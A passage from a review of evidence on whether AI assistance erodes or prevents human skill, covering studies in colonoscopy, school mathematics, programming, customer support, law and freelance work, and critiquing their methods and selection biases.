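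An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), welcomes this as the first robust evidence that long-term AI use does not deskill doctors, but notes that the study covers one hospital and that the team included developers of the AI. The editorial wrongly says that the Polish study found the largest falls among less experienced doctors, when that study included no inexperienced doctors. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors may get better over three years anyway, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

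The Japanese patients may also have differed in ways that the matching missed. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. They suggested that AI might distract doctors from serious growths by drawing attention to trivial ones. The Japanese team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, too large for AI to help much in finding them, and that hidden differences between the patients were a more likely cause. This is reasonable, but it weakens the team's finding. If the patients examined without AI were sicker, their doctors had more to find, which could have kept detection rates up.

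In *Long-term impact of artificial intelligence on colorectal adenoma detection in high-risk colonoscopy*, Chow, Bell and colleagues (2024) report detection rates between 38.1% and 42.0% across four groups of examinations of high-risk patients, with no significant differences. These rates show no sign of a decline, but they are weaker evidence about doctors' unaided skill than a test of their performance after AI is taken away.

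The fall in the Polish study is therefore a serious warning, but later studies have not reproduced it. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to periods with and without AI and compare their unaided performance after each. Budzyń and colleagues call for such trials. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, said in June 2026 that more research was still needed to confirm the effect.

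### Trainees who learned with AI

The doctors in Poland already knew how to find adenomas. The worry for beginners is that they will never learn the skill, which is called never-skilling. The best evidence on this from colonoscopy is encouraging. Orzeszko and colleagues studied six doctors in Poland who had each completed at least 500 supervised colonoscopies as trainees, three with AI and three without. They then looked at the first 1,000 examinations each doctor did without AI after training.

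The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. The AI-trained doctors also found sessile lesions, flat growths that are easy to miss, more often (12.5% against 7.1%). Orzeszko and colleagues think trainees learned from the frequent alerts to inspect the bowel more thoroughly, which would explain why they also took longer.

This kind of AI may be unusually good for learning. When it marks a growth that the trainee has overlooked, the trainee sees the mistake immediately and still has to examine the growth and decide what to do. An AI that writes a whole patient note gives a beginner much less to practise. But the study compares only three doctors with three others, and they were not randomly assigned to their training, so the AI-trained group might have been more careful from the start.

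The seven less experienced doctors in Norway did not keep such an advantage. Pedersen and colleagues report that these doctors found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. Adjusted for which doctors did the examinations, the final rate was no better than the first (odds ratio 1.03). The test was weak because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the final period. That period also came about 17 months after the first on average, long enough that improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill. The doctors used AI for only about 100 examinations each, compared with 500 or more in the Polish training, so both results may be right.

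### Mammograms and written cases

Finding a polyp mainly requires seeing it. Diagnosing the reflux patient requires the kind of judgement that the pilots seemed to lose more easily, but there is much less evidence on doctors' judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews AI in diagnosis, based on nine main studies. Only one of them, the Polish colonoscopy study, tests doctors' unaided skill after regular use of AI. The review misses the Norwegian and Japanese work, so it may also have missed studies in radiology, pathology or other fields.

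The strongest radiology evidence that Sánchez describes is a Swedish trial of radiologists working with AI. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard method, in which two radiologists read each image. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common. The trial showed a clear benefit to patients, but it did not show how well the radiologists would read without AI after several years. They would have much less practice unless they used the time saved to read other images.

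In a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning, doctors with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model released in 2023, scored 76% on written cases, and doctors without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors evidently made little use of GPT-4's better answers, so the trial is probably weak evidence about doctors who have come to depend on AI. It cannot show deskilling either, because it compares two groups at one point in time. Sánchez also reviews studies in which wrong AI advice misled doctors, but wrong advice can mislead even a doctor whose own skill is intact.

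### What health workers fear

In a survey described in Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* (2026), 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses were concerned about deskilling from over-reliance on AI. The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 355 clinicians and 254 patients in March 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients* (2026). Wolters Kluwer has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells UpToDate, a medical reference service that doctors use to check AI answers.

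These figures measure worry, and nobody tested whether the people who worried had become worse at their jobs. Scientific American says the respondents worried about losing their own skills, but the published results refer to deskilling in general. The difference is large in the American Medical Association's *Physician AI sentiment report* (2026), where 70% of doctors were concerned about skill loss among students and residents, 40% about their colleagues and only 28% about themselves.

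Doctors could be right about trainees, who have more to learn, but wrong about themselves, because people often misjudge their own ability. The 28% is therefore no better a measure of actual loss than the 77%. Some of the fear may come from the Polish study, which appeared seven months before the Wolters Kluwer survey. If so, the survey is not fully independent evidence that the study was right.

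## Experiments that give people AI and then take it away

The Polish colonoscopy study could not fully separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed that winter. Randomly assigning who gets AI addresses this problem. The groups should otherwise be alike, so a difference in their unaided performance afterwards is probably an effect of having had AI. Several teams have now run randomized experiments that give people AI and then take it away. Most lasted about an hour or less and used tasks that participants were still learning or had probably not done for a while.

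### Fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, starting with easy ones such as 5/6 − 1/3. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so anyone who typed "answer?" got the right answer at once. Then the sidebar disappeared, and both groups did the same last three problems alone. Everyone could skip problems. There was no penalty for wrong answers and pay did not depend on the score, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

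The people who had used AI solved 57% of the last three problems, while the controls solved 74%. The AI users also skipped more of these problems (20%, compared with 11% for the controls).

Much of this gap may come from which participants the researchers excluded. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to ensure that everyone left could do basic fractions. But AI users who could not do fractions could still pass this check by copying answers, while controls who could not do them failed. Together with a simple attention check, the rule removed 43 of 163 controls (26%) but only 6 of 191 AI users (3%).

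A rough calculation suggests that selection could explain most or all of the 17-point gap between the groups. If the two groups started out alike, about 50 AI users would have failed without help, so some 44 weak participants stayed in the AI group while people like them left the control group. Suppose AI did no harm, so that the other 141 AI users solved 74% of the last problems, just like the controls. If the 44 solved none, the AI group would average 56%, almost exactly what Liu and colleagues observed. If the 44 solved a quarter, the group would average 62%, and selection would still account for 12 of the 17 points.

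Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and repeated the experiment with 667 people. This time everyone first attempted three easy problems without help, and the researchers dropped those who solved none. Because the check came before anyone had AI, it removed similar shares of both groups (11.7% of AI users and 12.9% of controls). The controls also had a sidebar of worked examples they had already seen, which the researchers removed at the same time as the AI.

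In the repeat experiment, AI users solved 71% of the final problems and controls solved 77%. The reported interval for this difference corresponds to a loss of roughly 1 to 12 percentage points. AI users skipped 10% of the problems and controls skipped 7%, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.24). The repeat therefore found harm to performance again, at about a third of its original size, but gave much weaker evidence that AI users gave up more often.

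The third experiment tested reading with 201 people. Each question gave two short texts, for example on whether bus lanes slow commuters down, and asked how the writer of one would respond to the other. After five questions with AI, the AI users answered three more without it and got 76% right, compared with 89% for controls. They skipped 8% of these questions, compared with 1% for controls. Answers given in under five seconds counted as skips because that is too little time to read the texts. The larger gap in this experiment is less certain than the six-point gap in the repeat, because this experiment was smaller, with 168 people after exclusions, and used only one opening question to screen them.

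### Giving up, or getting less practice

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner after using AI. People who have just watched AI solve each problem in seconds may start to expect that speed, so ordinary effort feels excessive. They also haven't learned what they can manage alone, so they have less reason to think another minute would help. The experiments did not test either explanation directly.

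Giving up can explain at most about half of the harm. In the first experiment, AI users skipped 9 percentage points more of the final problems than controls did and solved 17 points fewer. The differences were 3 and 6 points in the repeat, and 7 and 13 points in the reading test. Even if AI users would have solved every extra problem they skipped, about half of the gap would remain, because they also gave more wrong answers than controls did.

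Practice may explain the rest more simply. In both fraction experiments, the control group had just worked through about a dozen problems by hand, and one of the three test problems was identical to one of those. AI users who had asked the AI for that answer earlier had to work it out themselves for the first time in the test.

The Polish colonoscopy team, too, suspected that doctors made less effort on days without AI. Liu and colleagues' results give that idea some support, since people skipped clearly more in two of the three experiments. But an online volunteer who is paid a flat fee and has just lost the AI's help has much less reason to persist than a doctor looking for cancer.

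### Programmers learning a new tool

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people learning something they needed for professional work. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library (a set of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. More than half had been programming for at least seven years. Everyone had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them had an assistant based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

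The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. This difference is 0.74 standard deviations, but with so few people the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives slightly different averages in its summary, 50% with AI and 67% without. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so this result goes against its commercial interest.

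The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But all the AI users finished both tasks, while four of the 26 controls ran out of time.

The quiz gap was largest on debugging (working out why code fails). The typical participant without AI had run into three errors during the tasks, and the typical AI user had run into one. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio makes a program wait for a step to finish, and fixing them required learning an idea that the quiz tested. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they had to fix such errors. If so, the assistant spared its users some errors they would have learned from, along with trivial ones such as misspelled names.

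They also watched recordings of the AI users and sorted them into six patterns:

| How people used AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
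| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 33%, and the 12 in the last three averaged 69%, about the same as the controls. Shen and Tamkin describe the last three patterns as preserving learning.

The programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the table can't show that asking for explanations protected anyone. The 12 high scorers may have been the more curious or capable half of the AI group. If so, they should be compared with the more capable half of the controls, who presumably scored above 67%. The groups are also tiny, and the best-scoring one has two people.

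In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, software engineer Goedecke accepts that people learn less when AI writes their code, but disputes the finding that AI didn't save them time. Many AI users retyped the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it, which took longer and did not improve their scores. Goedecke calculates that the other AI users were 25% faster than those without AI. He adds that a programmer who learns less from each task may still learn as much overall by finishing more tasks.

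People who learn less per task with AI could make up for it by finishing more tasks, but they would have to work much faster. Someone who learns three-quarters as much per task has to finish a third more tasks to keep up. The AI group saved only about two minutes out of 25 on average, far less than that would require. The people who had AI write everything were the fastest, but if the quiz is a fair measure of learning, they would have had to finish about 70% more tasks than the controls to learn as much. Newer coding agents save much more time than GPT-4o did, but they also leave the programmer less to do. Shen and Tamkin expect such tools to reduce learning more, but they did not test one.

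Hidden AI use is a problem for online experiments in general. Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI in their first pilot used it anyway, as did about 25% in the second, despite stricter warnings. They then changed recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use outside help and required answers as fractions to discourage calculator use, but neither measure would stop someone from opening ChatGPT in another window. Hidden use by the control group would make AI look more harmful than it is, and hidden use by the AI group would make it look less harmful.

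### A term of mathematics lessons

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest of these experiments, which involved nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. It took place in classrooms, where staff could watch what students had on their screens. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised it, and then they sat an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The practice and the exam both counted towards students' grades, so they had more reason to try than Liu and colleagues' volunteers.

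The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three ways of practising. Some had only their notes and textbook. Others had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4. The rest had a guided tutor, also based on GPT-4, which had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and which followed an instruction to give hints and not answers. Adding the estimated effects to the control group's averages gives these scores:

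| | Practice, with AI if assigned | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guided tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. On the exam, the chatbot group scored 17% worse than the controls, a gap of 5.4 percentage points. The uncertainty range for this gap is about 3% to 30% of the control score. The tutor group did about as well as the controls, even though its practice scores had been more than twice as high. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, observes that a school looking only at practice work might have concluded that both tools had greatly improved learning.

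One possible cause is that the chatbot taught students mistakes, which would be mis-skilling. When Bastani and colleagues asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. It used a wrong method in 42% of its replies and made arithmetic errors in 8%. If the wrong methods had misled students, the loss should have been larger on exam problems whose practice versions the chatbot tended to solve with a wrong method, but it was about the same. Weak evidence suggested that the arithmetic errors did some harm.

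Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mainly used the chatbot as a crutch. The most common message students sent was, "What is the answer?" A student who copies the reply doesn't practise solving the problem, and so is less prepared for a similar one in the exam.

The students who had used the chatbot did not realize they had learned less than the others, and those who had used the tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better on the exam.

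### Experiments that found no loss, or a gain

Two later experiments, with puzzles and board games, did not find that people who had been given AI did reliably worse without it.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period when some of them could ask a simulated AI for help. Each puzzle gave six objects and five clues to their order. Each request revealed the position of one object and lost the person a fraction of a point. People were randomly assigned to have AI with a small deduction, AI with a larger deduction, or no AI. Afterwards, the three groups placed objects with similar accuracy (p = 0.91), but the small-deduction group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that had no AI. All three groups improved. The small-deduction group improved least on a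 combined measure of speed and accuracy, but the evidence for that difference is weak.

The experiment was not a strong test of heavy reliance. Of the 82 people who could ask for help, 33 never did. The AI revealed one position at a time, so participants still had to place the other objects themselves unless they kept paying for help. This help was closer to a hint than to the finished answers in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

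Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, tested people on endgames in Othello, a board game in which players try to cover a 64-square board with discs of their colour. The 111 people who had help from GPT-5.5 finished an endgame with 27.3 discs on average, compared with 21.5 for the 100 people without AI. Both groups then played two more endgames unaided. The people who had used AI averaged 0.25 more discs per game (interval −0.58 to +1.09), so any average loss was probably smaller than about half a disc, whereas the gain with AI help was nearly six discs. They also rated their unaided play as more successful than the other group rated theirs, although it was hardly any better.

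These participants may have been unusually good at learning from AI. Li and colleagues admitted only people who had passed a test on writing instructions for AI, and required each to send the assistant at least five messages. Having to keep discussing the game makes it harder to take one answer and stop thinking.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a benefit from access to AI. They gave 210 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it, and randomly chose which students could use ordinary ChatGPT. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been given access scored 6.3 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. The advantage was about as large on another test without AI a week later. Students who had been given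 access also broke the rules more often during the test, which may have inflated their scores.

The results are easier to compare on a common scale. The last column gives the difference in unaided performance between people who had AI and people who did not, in standard deviations:

| Experiment | Task | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | New programming library | −0.74 |
| Liu and colleagues, third experiment | Reading | −0.42 |
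| Liu and colleagues, repeat | Fractions | −0.20 |
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | School mathematics | −0.19 |
| Li and colleagues | Othello | +0.08 |
| Contractor and Reyes | New topic and essay | +0.25 |

A difference of −0.20 puts the average AI user at the 42nd percentile of the control group, and a difference of +0.25 at the 60th. The two most precise negative estimates, from the repeat of the fractions experiment and the Turkish school experiment, are both close to −0.20.

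The results may differ because the AI replaced different kinds of work. In the mathematics and programming experiments, it could do the same task that the test later required. Contractor and Reyes tested knowledge of a topic, and students in their study most often used ChatGPT to explain concepts. It also cut their drafting time by 10%, and they spent more time reading and searching for information. They had a reason to learn, because they knew they could win money by answering test questions correctly. Liu and colleagues paid participants only a flat fee, and the quickest way to earn it was to type "answer?".

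Evidence from other settings fits this explanation. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic conversation while an AI judged and guided them, and improved by almost a full standard deviation. The participants did the work themselves, and the AI commented on it. Tsipursky suggests that customer feedback may similarly help explain why support agents appear to have kept some of their gains when their AI assistant was unavailable.

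### Asking for answers and asking for hints

People may be able to avoid the loss by asking for hints instead of answers. In the repeat of the fractions experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who said they had mainly asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as the controls. All these groups had done about equally well on the three easy opening problems, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that they started with similar skill and motivation.

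One reason to doubt this is that the people who said they had not used the AI at all solved 89% of the final problems, 12 percentage points more than the controls, who had also worked without AI. Not using AI therefore cannot explain the difference. There were only 37 of these people, so luck may have played a part, but they were probably also more capable or more determined, in ways that three easy problems could not detect. The people who asked for hints may have differed from the people who asked for answers in the same way. Liu and colleagues warn that these comparisons are not necessarily causal.

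The board-game and puzzle studies have the same limitation. In Othello, people who explained their thinking to the assistant more often tended to play better afterwards (correlation 0.36), and those who asked for moves more often tended to play worse (−0.22). Li and colleagues checked several measures of skill from before the AI was available, including whether the player's first move was right, and found them unrelated to how often players explained their thinking. Earlier skill is therefore less likely to explain the result, but people who enjoy thinking about the game may both talk about it more and play it better. In the logic puzzles, people who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help improved more, which Wu and colleagues also describe as an association. The number of requests was unrelated to improvement.

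Li and colleagues did establish one causal step, that the way players ask changes the help they get. They reworded messages that players had sent and replayed them to the assistant with the same board and conversation. Rewording a message as a direct request for the next move made the assistant give the answer more often, and rewording it as a question about the previous move made the assistant describe the state of the board more often. They could not tell from the replays whether that help changes what players learn.

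The two AI groups in the Turkish school provide the closest thing to a randomised comparison of hints and answers. Students did not choose which AI to use, and classes with the hint-giving tutor scored about five points higher on the exam than classes with the plain chatbot. The tutor also had the correct solutions, so the two differed in accuracy as well as in whether they gave answers. Since the chatbot's mistakes seem to explain little of the loss, withholding the answers probably mattered more. An experiment that varied only whether the AI gave answers would settle the question.

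### Missed learning and lost expertise

Ten minutes with a chatbot cannot erode a skill that took years to build, so the people in Liu and colleagues' experiments probably knew as much about fractions at the end as at the beginning. But the AI users had missed a refresher that the controls got. The AI users who mainly asked for answers scored 11 points lower on the final problems than on the opening ones. However, the final problems were harder overall, so the drop is not good evidence that these users had forgotten anything. After practising, the controls scored about as well on the harder problems as on the easy ones.

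The programmers had no knowledge of Trio to lose. The Turkish students were revising topics that a teacher had already covered, which is closer to keeping up an existing skill, but missed practice is enough to explain their lower scores. These experiments are therefore evidence about never-skilling and effort. They provide little evidence about whether the doctor with the reflux patient will lose the ability to diagnose chest pain. Studies like the Polish and Norwegian ones are better suited to that question.

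These experiments still matter for experienced people, because professionals in most fields have to keep learning new tools, rules and treatments. Many of the programmers who learned less about Trio had years of experience. Someone who lets AI handle each new thing could fall behind the field without forgetting anything they knew. This was part of what went wrong at the accounting firm, where accountants stopped keeping up with the rules once the software applied them.

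Little is known about how long the effects last. Liu and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin, and Bastani and colleagues all tested people in the same session in which they had used AI.

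## Evidence from customer support, programming, law and freelance work

The strongest evidence against deskilling comes from customer support, where researchers followed workers for months instead of testing them within the hour. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered small businesses' questions about a Fortune 500 company's software by chat. Most worked from the Philippines, and a typical chat lasted about 40 minutes.

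From autumn 2020, the company gave some agents an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The assistant suggested replies and relevant help pages, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Only two people were available to train agents on it, so members of the same team started in different months. This let the researchers compare each agent's progress with that of colleagues who didn't have the assistant yet.

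With the AI assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more. The most skilled fifth showed no significant change in speed, but resolved a slightly smaller share of their chats and got slightly lower customer ratings. New agents started at about 1.8 problems an hour with or without AI. Those who had it reached 2.5 after two months, while those who never got it took eight to ten months.

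### Working through an outage

Those figures describe work done with AI, but occasional outages, lasting from a few minutes to a few hours, also showed how agents worked without the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that agents' chats during outages were 15% to 25% shorter than before they got the assistant, so the agents had apparently learned something they could use without it.

The size of this gain is uncertain. Chats were only 10% to 15% shorter when the assistant was working, and it would be odd for agents to be faster without help than with it. Outages were rare, so the estimate is noisy, and customers may have had easier problems during them. Some outages didn't cut off everyone, so some agents may still have been getting suggestions. The researchers relied on chat length because they could not tell which individual chats ended in a solution, but a chat can be short because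 the agent solved the problem or gave up on it.

The pattern over time is more convincing. Agents who had an outage one month after getting the assistant were not much faster than before they had it, but after three months they were. If this result came from agents who still received suggestions during outages, it should have appeared in the first month, as the gain from the working assistant did. Ordinary experience doesn't easily explain it either, because agents who often ignored the suggestions were no faster during outages, although they had spent the same months on the job. The gain came from agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but they chose to do so and may have been quicker learners anyway.

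### Why the support agents learned

The assistant's suggestions contained techniques that agents could reuse. The supplier had trained it to give extra weight to chats by top performers, who tend to ask more questions before offering a solution. A new agent who sends a suggested question and sees it uncover the problem learns a question that will work again, whereas copying the answer to one fraction problem teaches a student nothing that helps with the next. The agents' usual training was also poor. Managers coached them once a week on a handful of chats, and often just told them to work faster.

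The agents also kept doing much of the work themselves. On average they followed 38% of the suggestions, and 30% to 40% of chats had no suggestions even when the system was working normally. They therefore regularly practiced answering customers alone, unlike the Turkish students who asked a chatbot for each answer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not test which of these conditions mattered most.

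Agents may not keep getting this much practice. Those who had been sceptical followed more suggestions as the months passed, and so did the most skilled agents, even though the quality of their work had slipped a little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that some may have been relying on the assistant too much because an adequate reply was always at hand. A newer AI that can write nearly every reply would leave agents with less to do than GPT-3 did. The main outage result pools newcomers with veterans, so it is weak evidence on whether experienced agents lost any of their own skill.

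### Programmers

Evidence on programmers is harder to interpret because much of it relies on what people say about their skills or measures how well they work with AI. For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed six South Korean software engineers with at least six years' experience and eight students or recent graduates who had not yet started their careers. The engineers described using AI for work they would once have given to beginners. One, a start-up founder, had let many junior engineers go and said this had not affected productivity. But an engineer at a large company said juniors there did much the same work as before, now with AI.

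The students described getting good results without the struggle that used to come first. One had earned the same grade in two similar courses, but felt he had learned much more in the one where he did not rely on ChatGPT. He said that in the other course he mainly got better at using ChatGPT. He had tried doing assignments without AI, but gave up when classmates who used it got nearly perfect scores.

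Yu and Moon overstate the evidence when they describe the two courses as nearly a controlled comparison, because it rests on one student's memory of two different subjects. Better evidence that good coursework can hide weak learning comes from a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues, described in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026). They used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students and estimated that adopting AI raised homework scores and lowered closed-book exam scores. The students were not programmers and were not randomly assigned to use AI, but the exams did measure what they could do alone.

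Yu and Moon recruited their interviewees through their own contacts and did not test their skills. The interviews show how AI could take practice away from beginners and suggest that the effect depends on the employer. Feng, Yun and Wang (2026), whom Yu and Moon cite, studied juniors who already had jobs. They found that these juniors swung between relying on AI too much and cautiously avoiding it, and that company policy shaped their choices more than personal preference did.

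Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) addresses a different question with far more data, about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs. Claude read each session and rated how well the user understood the task. It also judged whether the session had succeeded and looked for evidence such as passing tests. By this measure, 15% of novices' sessions succeeded, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When something went wrong, novices abandoned the work 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

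Knowledge of the problem, such as an accountant's knowledge of which rules a program must enforce, mattered more than training in programming. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%.

These results suggest how a loss of skill might affect someone who still has AI. A programmer who slipped from expert to intermediate might succeed almost as often as before, while one whose understanding fell to a novice's level might succeed only half as often. But Anthropic compared different people rather than following anyone whose skill declined. Claude also judged expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a user could look less expert because the session went badly. Anthropic partly accounted for other differences between sessions by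 comparing those with similar work, value and subject matter.

In the sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as what code to write, so they got less practice at coding than at planning. If unpracticed skills fade here as they do elsewhere, the ability to write and debug code should fade before the ability to plan a program.

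Neither Anthropic nor Yu and Moon tested whether programmers who have directed AI agents for a year can still write code alone. Shen and Tamkin tested programmers without AI, but only on a library that was new to them.

### A trial with law students

Most trials of AI in legal work have measured what people produce while using it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a trial in which 59 law students drafted documents much faster with GPT-4 but hardly any better. *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports that newer tools improved quality as well. Neither result shows how well the students could do the work on their own afterwards.

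Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, law professors at the University of Minnesota, tested this in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (2026). They recruited about 100 second- and third-year students and randomly chose half to use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first of four tasks. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* sets out the design:

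| Task | Time allowed | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Read five legal sources and write a memo explaining the rule | 75 minutes | One group only |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions with no notes | 10 minutes | Nobody |
| Write a second memo applying the rule to a new case | 60 minutes | Nobody |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Everybody |

Students' first memos were 50% to 70% better with AI, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. The students who had used AI then showed no worse comprehension than those who had worked without it, and they wrote better second memos on their own. The professors had predicted that the AI users would do worse alone, because they had engaged less with the sources.

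Schwarcz explains the result in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* by saying that AI helped students understand the rule and that they took this understanding into the next task. The advantage on the second memo disappears when the analysis adjusts for the quality of the first.

A simpler explanation is that students could consult their first memo while writing the second, so those who had used AI had better notes. Adjusting for the quality of the notes would remove that advantage too, whether or not the students understood the law any better. The multiple-choice questions are a cleaner test of what students had learned, because nobody had notes. The professors found no harm from AI on those questions, which still differs from what they expected.

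In Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), a reader objected that students without AI had too little time to absorb the sources. One of the professors argued that they had enough time because the sources ran to less than 5,000 words and these students used an average of 69 of their 75 minutes. But an average so close to the limit could mean that many were rushed, in which case the trial compared AI-assisted reading with hurried reading. The professor's response to the concern about time was that lawyers often work under time pressure.

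The professors also told the AI group to read the sources, check the AI's summary against them and ask follow-up questions, which most users aren't told to do. This is closer to how Contractor and Reyes's students used ChatGPT to learn about a topic than to copying an answer. Schwarcz said that a different design might have produced the harm they had predicted.

In the last task, students with weak memos improved them with AI, while students with strong memos made theirs worse. Some of this may be regression to the mean. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with 20 minutes left accepted changes that made their wording less precise. The best support agents also did slightly worse work with AI, so the risk to strong performers may not be limited to law.

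The whole trial took three hours, but almost six in ten of the more than 1,800 law students surveyed by the Thomson Reuters Institute (2026) use AI for academic work several times a week. Schwarcz considers the long-term effect on skills the biggest risk and says there are no data on it yet. He bans his own first-year students from using AI.

### Freelancers who check the machine's work

Freelancers may lose practice without choosing to use AI, because clients can use it first. Rajpal (2026) argues in *From Producing to Validating* that clients now generate routine text or code themselves, then hire a freelancer to find and fix the faults. Someone who used to write articles now spends the day correcting AI drafts. Freelancers learn mostly through paid work and have no employer to train them, so they get less practice at original writing when clients stop buying it.

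Translators went through this earlier. As machine translation improved, agencies increasingly paid them to correct its output, at a lower rate than for translating from scratch. Whether this leaves a translator worse off depends on how much time correcting saves. Suppose correcting a page pays 40% less than translating it. A translator who needs half as long earns 20% more per hour, while one who needs 80% as long earns 25% less. Rajpal points out that fluent but wrong text can take more care to repair than to translate afresh.

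Rajpal expects better AI to take over the checking too. Freelancers who had spent years on repairs would then have lost their old craft without learning a new one.

This position paper makes a case but does not test it. Its account of what clients want rests partly on interviews that Rajpal has not yet published. It also cites research showing that freelancers in occupations exposed to AI lost contracts and income. Those losses are evidence of falling demand, and lower pay for a simplified job is deskilling in Braverman's older sense, but neither falling demand nor lower pay shows that any freelancer has become a worse writer or programmer.

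The support agents learned from suggestions they had to judge and edit, which is a reason to doubt that checking always erodes skill. They also saw at once how the customer reacted, but a freelancer who returns a corrected draft may never hear whether the corrections were right. Checking probably maintains skill best when people already know what good work looks like and find out what they missed, and a beginner on a freelance platform may have neither advantage.

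### What executives report

Goel, Martin and Kaffe (2026), in *When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills*, surveyed 70 senior executives for Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. Half said they were already seeing deskilling in their organisations, and more than 60% expected it to pose a material threat within three to five years. The executives thought judgement and decision-making were most at risk. Only one company in ten had launched a company-wide strategy or targeted measures against deskilling, and a third had never explicitly discussed it.

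Many of these executives are worried, but the survey did not test any employee's skill, and executives mostly see work that people have done with AI. Even if BCG had picked the 70 executives at random, the figure of one half would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. BCG also sells companies advice on managing AI and their staff.

Almost 90% of the executives pointed to staff relying on AI output without challenging it, and more than half to a weaker sense of responsibility for results. Much of what they described is not strictly a loss of skill. An employee who could find an error but doesn't look for it shows automation bias. The 53% who said junior staff were developing more slowly were closer to describing never-skilling.

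### The professions compared

The table also includes the professions from earlier sections, such as pilots and accountants, whose tools were not generative AI. The results do not support a single conclusion, because some studies measured established skills and others measured how well people learned something new.

| Profession | Best study | Outcome measured | Direction without the tool | Main weakness |
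|---|---|---|---|---|
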